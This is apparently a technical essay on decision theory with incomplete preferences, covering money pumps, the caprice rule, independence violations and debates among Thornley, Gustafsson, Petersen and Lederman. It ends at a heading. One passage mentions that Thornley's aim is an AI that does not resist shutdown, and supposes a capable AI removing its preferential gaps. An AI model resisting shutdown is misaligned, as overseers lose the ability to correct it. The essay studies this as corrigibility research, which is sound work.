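Thornley illustrates gaps with someone choosing between two careers, who cares about love and money but has no exact exchange rate between them. Becoming an accountant (A) scores 0 for love and 10 for money, and becoming a musician (B) scores 10 for love and 0 for money. She has two utility functions. U₁ gives love a weight of 0.4 and money a weight of 0.6, and U₂ reverses the weights. In the table below, each plus or minus sign adds or removes one point from the career's main attraction.

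| Career | U₁ | U₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| A | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| A− | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| A−− | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| B | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| B− | 3.6 | 5.4 |

She prefers A+ to A and A to A− because both functions rank them in that order. U₁ ranks every version of A above every version of B, and U₂ ranks every version of A below every version of B, so she has a gap between any version of A and any version of B.

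In the Single-Souring Money Pump, which Gustafsson takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, the agent starts with A. The exploiter offers to swap A for B and, if she accepts, to swap B for A−. She could accept both offers without acting against a preference. She would then end up with A−, though she could have kept A.

But she isn't forced to accept both trades. If she stops after the first, the exploiter has only exchanged B for A, which may not benefit him. Gustafsson calls this kind of pump non-forcing and considers it a poor exploitation scheme.

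The caprice rule removes the risk by excluding A−, because A was available and she prefers A. She may still keep A, or swap it for B and stop there. Weatherson's version gives the same answer, since a function that justified both trades would have to rank A− at least as high as A.

Thornley had earlier proposed the simpler policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one already turned down. That is enough here, because once she has given up A for B, the policy stops her from taking A−.

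### The single-sweetening pump

One simple policy, which Thornley attributes to the AI researcher John Wentworth, is to trade only for something one strictly prefers. It works against the single-souring pump, because the agent would refuse the first offer and keep A. But suppose that the exploiter offers B for A and then, if she accepts, A+ for B. She would again refuse the first offer, and so keep A when two trades would have given her A+.

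Looking ahead does not help someone who follows this policy. She knows that if she held B, she would refuse A+, because she does not strictly prefer A+ to B. She therefore sees the first offer as a choice between A and B, and she keeps A.

Weatherson had already used this kind of case against a rule he called Conservatism, which also allows only trades for something strictly preferred. Suppose a person has $32 and can swap it for the bet worth $30 to $40, and then swap the bet for $37. She foresees that she would not swap the bet for $37, so she keeps her $32. If the second offer were $42, she would foresee accepting it and would make both trades. The policy fails only when the final offer is better than what she started with but she doesn't strictly prefer it to the bet.

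Thornley's earlier policy does not help either, because at the first offer the agent has not yet turned anything down. Under the caprice rule, she also may not settle for something strictly worse than a result she could still secure. This rules out A, since A+ is available. She must take B, and can then keep it or exchange it for A+.

Whether the person who keeps A has been "pumped" depends on the definition. She satisfies Gustafsson's principle of unexploitability, because she has paid nothing and has exactly what she would have had by refusing every offer. Gustafsson also points out that even an expected utility maximiser has to forgo a sure benefit when it faces an infinite series of ever better offers, because wherever it stops, it could have done better by stopping later. But in a tree with two offers, the person who keeps A could have avoided forgoing a sure benefit by taking the best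 version of A.

### Why the rule never requires a dispreferred choice

An agent could avoid many pumps by forcing itself to act against its preferences, which is the charge against resolute choice. Thornley argues that an agent with gaps never has to do this. His proof concerns the policy of not choosing anything worse than an option already turned down, and makes three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
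- The agent knows in advance which offers it will receive.
- The agent can use backward induction to predict its later choices.

Suppose the agent can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C. If it moves on, at least one of B and C is not strictly worse than A, since otherwise it would have foreseen a worse result and taken A. Now suppose, for contradiction, that the policy later makes it act against a preference. It would have to reject B because it prefers A to B, and take C even though it prefers B to C. By transitivity, it then prefers A to C as well. Both B and C are therefore strictly worse than A, so the agent would have taken A instead of moving on.

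The coffee drinker's circular preferences show why the proof needs transitivity. If she turned down one lump (A) and then had to choose between two (B) and three (C), the policy would forbid B, because she prefers A to B. She would have to take C, even though she prefers B to C.

The other two assumptions make it fair to blame the agent's preferences for a loss. An agent that gives up A without knowing what comes next may be left with only worse options. Thornley attributes such a loss to ignorance or poor reasoning.

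A short argument extends his result to the full caprice rule in any finite tree without chance events. At the start, the agent picks a target that is not strictly worse than any other available outcome. Moving through the tree can remove available outcomes but never add any, so the agent never reaches a node where it could get something it strictly prefers to its target. With chance events, the argument can fail for an agent that violates independence.

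### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson agrees that the single-souring pump is easy to avoid, but he thinks a rational agent would avoid it differently. If she accepts both trades, her sequence of choices is irrational, because she ends with A− when she could have kept A. He assumes an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences were already irrational. By decision-tree separability, the second trade is not irrational, because A is no longer available and she does not prefer B to A−. So the first trade must be irrational.

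He adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will actually do later. The first trade is therefore irrational even if she would have stopped at B, so she should keep A.

Gustafsson generalises this into a precautionary form of backward induction. Roughly, an agent should not move on to a later choice that might leave it with something worse than it can have now, unless that choice might also leave it with something better. Here "might" covers any outcome the agent could reach without choosing irrationally later. This rule stops both simple pumps. In the single-sweetening pump, for example, the agent takes B, because B can lead to A+ and cannot lead to anything worse than A.

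Precaution fails in a decision tree from Hammond, where the agent first picks whether to choose between A− and B or between A and B−. Whichever it picks, it might end with a soured version of something it could have had. Still, an exploiter couldn't rely on this, because the agent might instead end with A or B.

The Precaution Money Pump turns the agent's caution against it. The person choosing a career starts with A and knows that she will receive up to four offers, and that accepting any of them ends the sequence:

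1. The exploiter offers A− for A.
2. If she declines, he offers A−− for A.
3. If she declines again, he offers B for A.
4. If she declines a third time, he offers B− for A.

At the last offer she has a gap between A and B−, so she might choose either. Declining the third offer could therefore leave her with B−, which is worse than B, and could not get her anything she prefers to B, so by Precaution she takes B. The second offer is therefore a choice between A−− and B, and she might take either. Declining the first offer could then leave her with A−−, which is worse than A−, and could not get her anything she prefers to A−. So she accepts A−, although refusing every offer would have left her with A.

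This pump works only if she still lacks a preference when either option is made worse, so that she has no preference between A and B− and none between B and A−−. Gustafsson defends this assumption by arguing that whatever makes two options hard to compare should work in both directions. If she also still lacks a preference after many small losses of money, he can extend the sequence so that she pays a large sum at the start.

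The table shows where each way of choosing can leave her.

| Pump | Precaution, with each choice made afresh | Trade only for what she strictly prefers | Caprice rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | A | A | A or B |
| Single-sweetening | B or A+ | A | B or A+ |
| Precaution | A− | A | A or B |

Under the caprice rule, she declines the first two offers. She can then take B, but if she declines it, she may not take B− and ends up with A. The forward-looking part of the rule matters at the first offer because, if she expected to take B later, she would see herself as choosing between A− and B. Thornley's earlier policy would not stop her from taking A− at that point, since she has turned nothing down yet.

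### Plans as tie-breakers

In this pump, the caprice rule requires her to keep A at the last offer because of something she did earlier. Gustafsson discusses a similar approach, weak resoluteness, which the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described in 1995. A weakly resolute agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This approach fails against the Independence Money Pump but works here, because if she plans to refuse every offer, she never receives one that she prefers to A.

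Gustafsson argues that the plan blocks the pump only if departing from it would be irrational. If taking B− at the last offer would be just as acceptable as following the plan, she might take it, and the precautionary reasoning goes through. He sees nothing that would make taking B− irrational. When she made the plan, she did not prefer ending with A to ending with B−. Presumably she ruled out B− only because B was available and better, and at the last offer B is no longer available. Taking B− would make her earlier refusal of B look like a mistake, but he thinks this is no reason against taking B− now.

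Thornley answers that an agent with gaps can keep to its plan without going against its own preferences. Unlike the plans of the coffee drinker and the person with the $1M/$3M pattern, the plan of someone with a gap between A and B− only settles a choice where she prefers neither option. She has a good reason to follow it, since doing so keeps her from ending up with something worse than she could have had.

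An agent that can protect itself so easily has little reason not to. If the question is what capable agents will do, that is enough, even though it doesn't show that departing from the plan would be irrational.

Weatherson replies that a sequence of choices can be irrational without containing an irrational choice. It might be reasonable to believe that Oswald killed Kennedy, and also reasonable to believe that he did not, but not to believe both. Similarly, someone who has sold the bet worth $30 to $40 for $32 should not buy it back for $38. Buying it at that price would have been fine by itself, and she has learned nothing new about the bet, but the two trades together lose her $6.

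Gustafsson objects that a ban on a sequence is useless if it never changes what the agent should choose at any particular moment. If the ban requires the agent to refuse B− at the last offer, then taking B− there is irrational, and separability is false. An agent that follows the caprice rule remembers what it has turned down and acts on it, so it has to accept that separability is false. Giving up separability is a smaller sacrifice for this agent than for one that violates independence, which has to refuse something it prefers.

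Gustafsson's precautionary rule also seems too strict for an agent that can predict its own choices. It forbids someone in the single-souring pump to trade A for B even if she is certain that she would then keep B. Gustafsson replies that he assumes nothing about her beliefs, and suggests that the trade seems harmless only because we think it would be irrational for her to break her own tie-breaking rule. But her certainty that she won't end up with A− seems enough to make the trade harmless, whatever we think about breaking that tie-breaking rule.

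### When the agent does not know which offers will come

Wentworth's more practical objection is that real agents rarely know what they will be able to trade later. In an example from Wentworth and David Lorell, someone with a mushroom pizza can swap it for anchovy but doesn't know whether anyone will then offer pepperoni for the anchovy. Leaving a trade out of a decision tree treats it as having zero probability, and Wentworth suspects that the caprice rule works mainly because small trees are poor models of realistic environments.

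Thornley extends the rule to cover chance nodes. Suppose that after the agent swaps A for B, there is a 50% chance that someone will offer A+ for B. If the agent would accept with probability p, swapping A for B amounts to choosing a lottery that gives A+ with probability 0.5p and B otherwise. The agent can compare this lottery with A. If it strictly prefers one, it chooses that one. Otherwise, it may choose either. The same method works in larger trees, because the agent can predict its later choices and work out which lottery each earlier option leads to.

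The next table shows the expected utility of swapping A for B on each function in the career example, assuming that she would take A+ whenever she could. Keeping A is worth 6.0 on U₁ and 4.0 on U₂.

| Chance of being offered A+ | U₁ | U₂ | May she keep A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.30 | 5.20 | Yes |
| 80% | 6.08 | 4.72 | No |
| 100% | 6.60 | 4.40 | No |

If the chance is above about 77%, the swap is better on both functions, so the rule requires it. Below that, she may keep A, because keeping A is better on U₁ while the swap is better on U₂.

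A commenter objected that keeping A is a mistake even when the chance of the offer is only 50%, because swapping can turn out better and never worse. If she swaps A for B and the offer comes, she gets A+, which is better than A. If it doesn't come, she has B, which is not worse than A.

Thornley replies that "not worse" is too weak here. If the offer doesn't come, she has less money than she would have had with A, and money is one of the things she cares about. An agent should prefer a lottery that is at least as good as another in every state and better in some. But if we also count states where the agent merely has a gap between the two results, its preferences can go round in a circle. Take some event E and these four options:

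- B for sure.
- B− if E occurs, and A+ if not.
- A for sure.
- A− if E occurs, and B+ if not.

Each option beats the next by the commenter's standard. For example, B is better than B− if E occurs, and there is a gap between B and A+ if E does not occur. But the last option also beats the first, because B+ is better than B and there is a gap between A− and B. An agent that followed this standard would have cyclic preferences, which the Upfront Money Pump can exploit.

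An agent may miss A+ because an offer comes as a complete surprise. Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. Since the agent does not know what it missed, the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. If it had known, the caprice rule would have prevented the loss.

Another commenter suggested that this defence may prove too much. A short-sighted agent with cyclic preferences could also pay again and again without seeing a reason to change. On this view, capable agents avoid such losses because something else, such as evolution or a training process, has selected against them. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer could give a short-sighted agent complete preferences, but says this is a different argument from the claim that agents will complete their own preferences to avoid losses.

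### Petersen's choice rule

Thornley is interested in preferential gaps because he wants to design an AI that doesn't resist being shut down. He proposes giving the AI gaps between some of the courses of events it could bring about, so that it wouldn't give anything up to make one more likely than another. If gaps led to avoidable losses, a capable AI might have a reason to get rid of them.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formally defends this proposal. Wentworth and Lorell had argued that agents with gaps in their preferences will follow strictly dominated strategies, meaning that another available strategy would have given them something they strictly prefer. Petersen rejects this claim and presents theorems about how such agents can be invulnerable to these losses.

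Petersen's choice rule is called Dynamic Strong Maximality. An option is maximal if the agent does not strictly prefer any available alternative to it. The Precaution Money Pump shows why a rule for sequences has to apply maximality to whole plans. At the last offer, A and B− are both maximal, because there is a gap between them. At the start, a plan that ends with A is maximal but a plan that ends with B− is not, because B, which the agent prefers, is also available. An agent that checks only the options in front of it can therefore end with a dominated result even though each choice was maximal when it was made.

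Avoiding dominated results doesn't settle how much freedom the agent keeps. One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argued that the proposal makes the agent fill the gaps in its preferences at the start instead of gradually.

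## Does the caprice rule protect an agent that violates independence?

The caprice rule tells an agent how to choose between options that it does not rank. At the last choice of the Independence Money Pump, the person in the worked example prefers A to B, so the rule does not apply. To avoid the loss she must refuse A, and the rule cannot make her do that. Other violations of independence involve options that the agent does not rank, and the rule does help against some of them.

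### Seven kinds of violation

In his 2020 paper, Gustafsson lists seven ways to violate the biconditional version of independence. The table applies the caprice rule to each in the tree of the Independence Money Pump. In this tree, the agent holds BpC and can pay a fee to get B−pC−. If it doesn't pay, it can swap B for A if E occurs. Some rows exchange Gustafsson's A and B to fit this tree.

| Violation | What happens to the pump | Safe course that goes against no preference |
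|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B, BpC ≻ ApC | It works | None |
| A ≻ B, ApC ∼ BpC | It works once A− replaces A | None after the replacement |
| A ∼ B, BpC ≻ ApC | It works once B− replaces B | None after the replacement |
| A ≻ B, ApC ∥ BpC | She would take A, but does not prefer paying to ending with ApC | Decline, then take A |
| A ∼ B, ApC ∥ BpC | She need not take A, and does not prefer paying to ending with ApC | Decline, then take either |
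| A ∥ B, BpC ≻ ApC | She would pay to avoid ending with ApC, but need not take A | Decline, then keep B |
| A ∥ B, ApC ∼ BpC | She need not take A, and would lose nothing by taking it | Decline, then take either |

In the first row, the result depends on how the agent applies the rule. If she applies it to whole plans, she must decline the fee and keep B, because she prefers BpC to both alternatives. This is resolute choice, so Gustafsson's objections to refusing a preferred option apply in full. If she uses Thornley's method for chance nodes, she predicts that she will take A, and she pays as before.

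The second and third rows reduce to the first by Gustafsson's souring derivations.

### What changes when there is a gap

To see how a gap can help, suppose someone cannot decide how cautious to be. She evaluates lotteries both by expected utility and by the rank-dependent formula from the worked example, with the same utilities for money. She strictly prefers one lottery to another only if it scores higher on both.

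| Option | Expected utility | Rank-dependent value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.4 | 0.933 |
| Pay the fee (B−pC−) | 0.913 | 0.54 |
| Decline, then keep B (BpC) | 0.933 | 0.56 |
| Decline, then take A (ApC) | 0.667 | 0.50 |

She has a gap between A and B, but she prefers BpC to ApC. This violates the biconditional version of independence and puts her in the sixth row of the first table. The caprice rule requires her to decline the fee and keep B. At the last offer, she has no preference for A over B, so she gives up nothing she prefers by keeping B. Without the rule, she might take A and end up with a lottery that is worse on both standards than one she could have had.

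In the fourth row, a second rank-dependent formula, with w(p) = p², replaces expected utility as one of her standards. On this standard, B is worth 0.7, BpC 0.311 and ApC 0.444. She now prefers A to B on both standards, but there is a gap between the mixtures because the original formula favours BpC and the new one favours ApC. She can decline the fee and then take A, which she prefers to B. She ends with ApC and prefers no other available lottery to it.

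Here too, whether the rule permits her to pay the fee depends on how she applies it. Paying is worth 0.54 on the first standard and 0.291 on the second, so there is a gap between paying and ending with ApC. If she predicts that she will take A and compares only these two results, the rule permits her to pay. If she compares whole plans, the rule forbids it, because declining and keeping B is better than paying on both standards. To be safe, she has to refuse to pay because a plan she does not intend to follow is better.

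An agent with a gap between ApC and BpC may still have strictly reversed preferences when A is replaced by a worse version, A−. Suppose she prefers A to B by a wide margin and the gap between ApC and BpC is narrow. There may then be an A− that she still prefers to B, although she prefers BpC to A−pC. If an exploiter offers A− at the last choice, the agent faces a strict reversal, and the caprice rule no longer gives her an easy way to avoid exploitation.

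### Two harmless gaps can add up to a loss

The table covers only one tree, and an agent can be safe in that tree but exploitable in another. Suppose, for example, that someone has the Allais preferences but has a gap between A, which is $1M for sure, and B, which is a 10/11 chance of $5M. She prefers A to B when each comes with an 89% chance of $1M, and prefers B to A when each comes with an 89% chance of nothing. Each preference by itself is a violation of the sixth kind, which the caprice rule handles.

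The Constant-Outcomes Money Pump uses both preferences. If she follows them after the toss, she pays the later fees, and if she pays at the start to avoid those fees, she also loses money. To avoid a dominated result, she must therefore plan to refuse, on at least one side of the coin, a trade she strictly prefers. The gap between A and B does not help her, because she never has to choose between them.

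An agent is safe in every finite tree, with or without chance nodes, if some expected utility function agrees with all its strict preferences. The agent can choose by maximising that function. It then never picks an option at any node when it strictly prefers another, because the preferred option would have higher expected utility. For the same reason, it does not strictly prefer any other plan to the whole plan it follows. The person who cannot decide between expected utility and the rank-dependent formula meets this condition, because expected utility is one of her standards. The person with the Allais preferences does not meet it, because no expected utility function agrees with both preferences.

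### Does the pump need completeness?

Thornley has argued that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all depend on completeness. If so, those arguments don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. Gustafsson's argument for the strong version of independence does assume completeness.

But the Independence Money Pump and the Constant-Outcomes Money Pump work without assuming completeness. Thornley's point therefore shows only that money pumps cannot establish the whole axiom without completeness, not that an agent with incomplete preferences can violate the axiom safely.

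Cases that combine a strict preference with an indifference are harder to classify. Gustafsson's derivation of a full reversal from A ≻ B and ApC ∼ BpC uses transitivity to conclude that BpC ≻ A−pC, and his main argument for transitivity relies on completeness. Without completeness, he can still defend a weaker principle, Strong Acyclicity. Under this principle, an agent that likes each option in a series at least as much as the next does not strictly prefer the last to the first. This rules out a preference for A−pC over BpC but allows a preferential gap between them, which would block the derivation.

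An agent with gaps could try to use this opening, but if it is truly indifferent between the two mixtures, it should prefer BpC once replacing A with A− makes the first mixture worse in a way it cares about. If it doesn't, it had a gap between the mixtures rather than indifference, and its violation belongs in the fourth row of the table.

### Chance nodes and Thornley's proof

Thornley's proof that his policy never requires a dispreferred choice covers cases where the agent compares the same outcomes at every node. With chance nodes, the agent compares whole lotteries at the start and only parts of them later. The proof therefore does not establish whether an agent that violates independence can follow the rule without choosing against a preference, and in the Allais case it cannot.

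The proof extends to an agent that has gaps in its preferences but satisfies the strong version of independence. Suppose the agent begins with a plan that is not strictly worse than any other available plan. Suppose also that it has probability p of reaching a node where the plan prescribes B but the agent would prefer A. Let C be the lottery the plan gives if the agent does not reach that node. By independence, A ≻ B implies ApC ≻ BpC. But a plan that results in ApC was available at the start, so the original plan was strictly worse than another, which contradicts the assumption. The agent can therefore keep to its plan without ever refusing something it prefers.

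Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, opposed the common strategy of relaxing independence to accommodate the Allais and Ellsberg choices. The ordering axiom, as he used the term, requires preferences to be complete and transitive. An editors' note after the article summarises his argument that if an axiom has to be given up, it should be ordering, because abandoning independence leads to incoherence in sequential choice.

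The worked example illustrates the kind of trouble he had in mind. The person there values the mixture BpC less when B is replaced by a sure sum that she likes exactly as much. An agent that has several utility functions and uses expected utility with each does not have this problem. If it is indifferent between B and a sure sum, the two have the same expected utility on every function, so swapping one for the other leaves the mixture's expected utility on every function unchanged.

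Peter Hammond and Edward McClennen both published comments on Seidenfeld's article, and their wider theories suggest two ways to resist its argument. Hammond's conditions on behaviour in decision trees imply complete preferences as well as independence, so an agent that gives up ordering also fails by his standard. An agent that follows the caprice rule violates his conditions because what it may take at a node can depend on what it has already turned down.

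McClennen's resolute choice suggests the opposite response. If an agent may let its past choices affect what it does now, it can keep to a plan whether its preferences have gaps or violate independence, so money pumps establish neither completeness nor independence. Both responses treat the two departures from expected utility alike, although only an agent that violates independence may have to act against a preference to keep to its plan.

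### Incomplete preferences against independence

Keeping independence while giving up completeness creates its own problem. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that when preferences are incomplete, independence can conflict with a principle he calls Negative Dominance. Under this principle, an agent that strictly prefers one lottery to another also strictly prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This is hard to deny for complete preferences, because if every outcome of the second lottery is at least as good as every outcome of the first, there seems to be no reason to prefer the first.

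Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* explains the conflict through Mira, a collector who always wants more marbles and more matchsticks but has no fixed exchange rate between them. She has a preferential gap between her present collection and a trade that gains her four matchsticks but loses her two marbles, and another between her collection and the reverse trade. In the Hard Game, a coin toss decides which of these trades she makes. Negative Dominance implies that she does not prefer the game to her present collection, because she prefers neither trade to it.

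Mira also values each good linearly and is neutral about risk, so she is indifferent between a gamble that changes only her number of matchsticks and its average yield, and likewise for marbles. Together with independence, this implies that she prefers the Hard Game. In the steps below, (4, −2) means four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles.

1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) is as good to her as her present collection, and so is an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4). By independence, she is also indifferent between her collection and a gamble that gives each of these four results with probability 1/4.
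2. Improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). She prefers the improved gamble to her collection.
3. Group the four results differently. An even chance of (−4, 4) or (0, 4) changes only her matchsticks, so it is as good as (−2, 4). An even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) changes only her marbles, so it is as good as (4, −2).
4. By independence, the improved gamble is as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2), which is the Hard Game. So she prefers the Hard Game to her collection.

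The result holds without strict linearity or risk neutrality. Lederman derives the same conflict for an agent that is cautious about gambles in a single good, provided that each such gamble is as good as some sure amount between its best and worst prizes and that suitable probabilities always exist. Mira also does not have to refuse every exchange between the two goods. She can have firm views about generous trades, as long as her preferences have gaps for trades in both directions.

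If Mira keeps independence, she faces a new risk in sequential choice. She would pay a small fee to play the Hard Game, and once the coin has landed she has a preferential gap between her prize and her original collection. She could then accept an offer to reverse the trade without going against a preference. If she does this whichever way the coin lands, she has paid to end up where she started. The caprice rule forbids that plan, and because she satisfies independence, it never makes her refuse something she prefers.

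If she keeps Negative Dominance instead, she has to violate independence. Lederman constructs such preferences and proves that they are consistent. Under them, Mira values a lottery at its average yield only when she can rank all its possible outcomes against each other, and she always prefers a lottery to one it stochastically dominates. Independence fails at the first of the four steps. She is indifferent between the gamble on marbles and her present collection, but when each is mixed with the gamble on matchsticks, she can't rank the two mixtures. This is the fifth kind of violation in the table, A ∼ B with ApC ∥ BpC.

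Some gap violations have a motive unrelated to the Allais preferences, and the caprice rule protects an agent that has them. Each of Mira's strict preferences in Lederman's construction favours the option with the higher expected total of marbles and matchsticks. That total is an expected utility function that agrees with all her strict preferences, so no finite tree can force her into a dominated result. She can also use this total to choose the Hard Game. Negative Dominance allows her to pick the game where she has no preference, though it forbids her to prefer it.

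Lederman is not sure which principle to give up. Keeping independence commits Mira to preferring a gamble for some feature of the gamble as a whole, even though she cares about gambles only for their prizes. Giving up independence needs a justification, and he has not found one. The usual defence of the Allais preferences appeals to caution, and Mira is not cautious.

A third option is to deny that rational preferences can have gaps, as Gustafsson does by assuming completeness. This would also rule out the last four rows of the table. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use a related conflict to argue against incomparable values in general. They show that if values can be incomparable, a weak form of Negative Dominance conflicts with the principle that a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

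In his paper on Mira, Lederman treats the puzzle as only weak evidence that preferences must be complete. If Mira knows that neither of two collections is better for her, it is hard to see what reason anyone could give her to form a preference between them.

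## In one decision problem, does a caprice agent act like an agent with complete preferences?

An agent that follows the caprice rule can have incomplete preferences, but Jeremy Gillen, a commenter on LessWrong, has argued that in any one decision problem it behaves like an agent with complete preferences. As he describes the rule, the agent picks a policy that no other available policy beats, choosing at random if there are several, and then carries it out without reconsidering. *All of EJT's Comments + Replies*, a page of comments Thornley posted as EJT, includes much of the exchange that followed.

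### How the claim arose

Gillen was commenting on the post *Why Not Subagents?*, in which Wentworth and Lorell imagine choosing a pizza together. Each can veto a trade, so together they act like a single agent with two utility functions, which prefers one topping to another only if both of them do.

| Topping | Lorell's utility | Wentworth's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 8 |
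| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pair prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two. A single utility function cannot represent these gaps as ties, because pepperoni and mushroom would then both have the same utility as anchovy, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni over mushroom.

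Wentworth and Lorell argue that the pair should fill the gaps by contract. Wentworth promises not to veto a trade of mushroom for anchovy, and Lorell promises not to veto a trade of anchovy for pepperoni. The pair then rank the toppings in the same order as the sums in the table. If one of these trades comes up more often than the other, the contract could leave one person worse off. To prevent this, they use random numbers drawn at signing to decide whether each promise takes effect. With suitable probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

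The contract helps because the pair otherwise accept only trades that they strictly prefer. Gillen tried to extend the argument to the caprice rule, using the single-sweetening pump, in which an agent can swap A for B and then B for A+. Suppose it makes the first swap with probability q and, if it has done so, makes the second with probability p. Its chances are then:

- A: 1 − q
- A+: pq
- B: q(1 − p)

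Before the first offer, the agent could pay a small fee to change how it chooses. It would then always make the first swap and keep B with probability q(1 − p). Its chance of getting B would stay the same, but it would get A+ in all the cases where it used to get A, which is a gain whenever q is below 1.

An agent that trades only for what it strictly prefers has q = 0. In the terms of Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, it is unexploitable, because its preferences never force it into a sure loss, but not opportunistic, because it forgoes a sure gain. An agent that follows the caprice rule never settles for A in this tree, so its q is already 1 and it would gain nothing by paying the fee. When Gillen saw this, he withdrew his argument and concluded that the agent has no reason to complete its preferences, because the rule already makes it act as if they were complete.

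### What counts as the same behaviour

Thornley denied that a caprice agent behaves like an agent with complete preferences. In his example, an agent swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then declines to swap A for B+, an improved version of B. The caprice rule allows this if the agent has a preferential gap between A and B and another between A and B+. If an agent with complete preferences judged each offer separately, the first two swaps would suggest that it was indifferent between A and B, so it should have accepted B+.

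Gillen replied to Thornley that an agent which likes A best and knows all the offers in advance could make the same choices, since nothing requires it to take the shortest route to A. In the test Gillen had in mind, an observer sees a single sequence of actions and knows what the agent believes about the world. The agent passes if the observer can construct a utility function over outcomes that could have produced that sequence.

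Taken literally, this test is too easy to pass. An agent that swaps A for B and then B for A− also passes, because a utility function that assigns 1 to A− and 0 to everything else leads to the same trades. The test becomes informative if the utility function must also agree with all the agent's strict preferences, so that it represents a completion of them.

In a finite tree without chance events, an agent that follows the caprice rule passes this stricter test, provided its strict preferences are transitive. The agent doesn't strictly prefer any other available outcome to the one it ends with. We can therefore rank that outcome above everything else available and fill the remaining gaps in any consistent way. This would create a cycle only if the agent already preferred some available outcome to the one it chose. The argument is harder when the agent also has preferences between lotteries,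 because a utility function has to agree with those too.

### Several utility functions at once

The mathematician Robert Aumann studied expected utility without completeness in 1962. He showed that, under the remaining axioms and a mild continuity condition, some utility function still agrees with all the agent's strict preferences. A single function loses information, though, because it also ranks pairs that the agent does not rank. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of functions can preserve this information. Their representation says that

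A ≿ B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every utility function in the set.

Thornley's career chooser, with her two ways of weighing love against money, is an example.

This representation assumes independence. C's contribution to the mixtures cancels under every utility function, just as it does under a single one. The biconditional version of independence therefore holds, and whenever there is a gap between A and B, there is also one between the mixtures.

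Some agents with gaps therefore have preferences that no set of expected utility functions can fully describe. Lederman constructed preferences for Mira, the collector of marbles and matchsticks, that satisfy Negative Dominance and violate independence as a result. The person who could not decide between expected utility and the rank-dependent formula has a gap between A and B but prefers BpC to ApC.

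### When an undominated policy is also a best policy

Suppose an agent has two utility functions, U₁ and U₂, and chooses among three policies, X, Y and Z. An observer looks for a weight w between 0 and 1 such that the chosen policy maximises w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂.

| Policy | U₁ | U₂ | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin between X and Y | 5 | 5 | 5 |

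If the agent cannot toss a coin, the caprice rule allows Z, because X is worse than Z on U₂ and Y is worse than Z on U₁. But no weight w on U₁ makes Z the best policy, because X scores at least 5 when w is at least 1/2, and Y scores more than 5 when w is lower.

If X, Y and Z were sure outcomes and the agent had no preferences between lotteries, we could rank Z at the top. But here the agent prefers an even chance of X or Y to Z, because the even chance scores higher on both functions. Any expected utility function that agrees with this preference must value at least one of X and Y above Z. This holds even if the agent can't toss a coin to choose between X and Y, so Gillen's claim can fail under the stricter test when the agent has to choose a definite policy.

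If the agent can toss a coin, the caprice rule forbids Z. More generally, suppose there are finitely many definite policies and utility functions, and the agent can choose any randomised policy. Every undominated policy then maximises some weighted sum of the utility functions:

1. Represent each policy by a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities on the agent's functions. Randomising between two policies gives the points on the line between them, so the available points form a convex set.
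2. Take an undominated point v. No available point is better than v on every function. The available set therefore does not overlap with the set of points that are better than v on every function, which is also convex.
3. A straight line can separate two convex sets that do not overlap, or a flat surface if there are more than two functions. The slope of the line gives a weight for each function, and no available point has a higher weighted sum than v.
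4. No weight is negative, because improving a point on one function never takes it out of the better set. With finitely many definite policies, we can choose weights that are all positive.

A weighted sum of utility functions is a utility function, and its expected value is the weighted sum of the expected utilities. If all the weights are positive, the sum agrees with every strict preference the agent has, so it represents a completion of the agent's preferences. A policy that maximises this sum is undominated, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum.

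The career example shows how the weights reproduce the caprice rule. In the single-sweetening pump, A+ is best if the weight on U₁ is above about 0.38, and B is best if it is lower. No positive weights make A best, and A is the outcome the rule forbids.

The weighted sum need not match either of the agent's own utility functions. If we add a policy W to the table that scores 6 on both U₁ and U₂, W has the highest weighted sum when w is between 0.4 and 0.6, but an agent that used only U₁ or only U₂ would choose X or Y instead.

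Picking at random among undominated policies can also lead to a dominated result. X, Y and W are all undominated, but an agent that tosses a coin between X and Y expects only 5 on each function, when W would have given it 6 on both. To avoid this, the agent has to treat the toss as part of its policy and check whether anything dominates that whole policy. An observer who sees only whether the agent followed X or Y would not notice the mistake, because each is best under some weights.

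Some philosophers would question whether the agent must prefer the coin toss to Z. Under Lederman's Negative Dominance, it does not have to, because it prefers neither X nor Y to Z. Francis and Gustafsson discuss a related principle, Statewise Maximality, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Under this principle, an agent may rationally not disprefer a gamble that is guaranteed not to result in an outcome it disprefers. Here, the principle would let the agent keep Z as an option, because it has no preference between Z and whatever the coin selects. If it then took Z instead of tossing the coin, no weighted sum of its functions could explain the choice.

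### Wald's theorem and choosing as if

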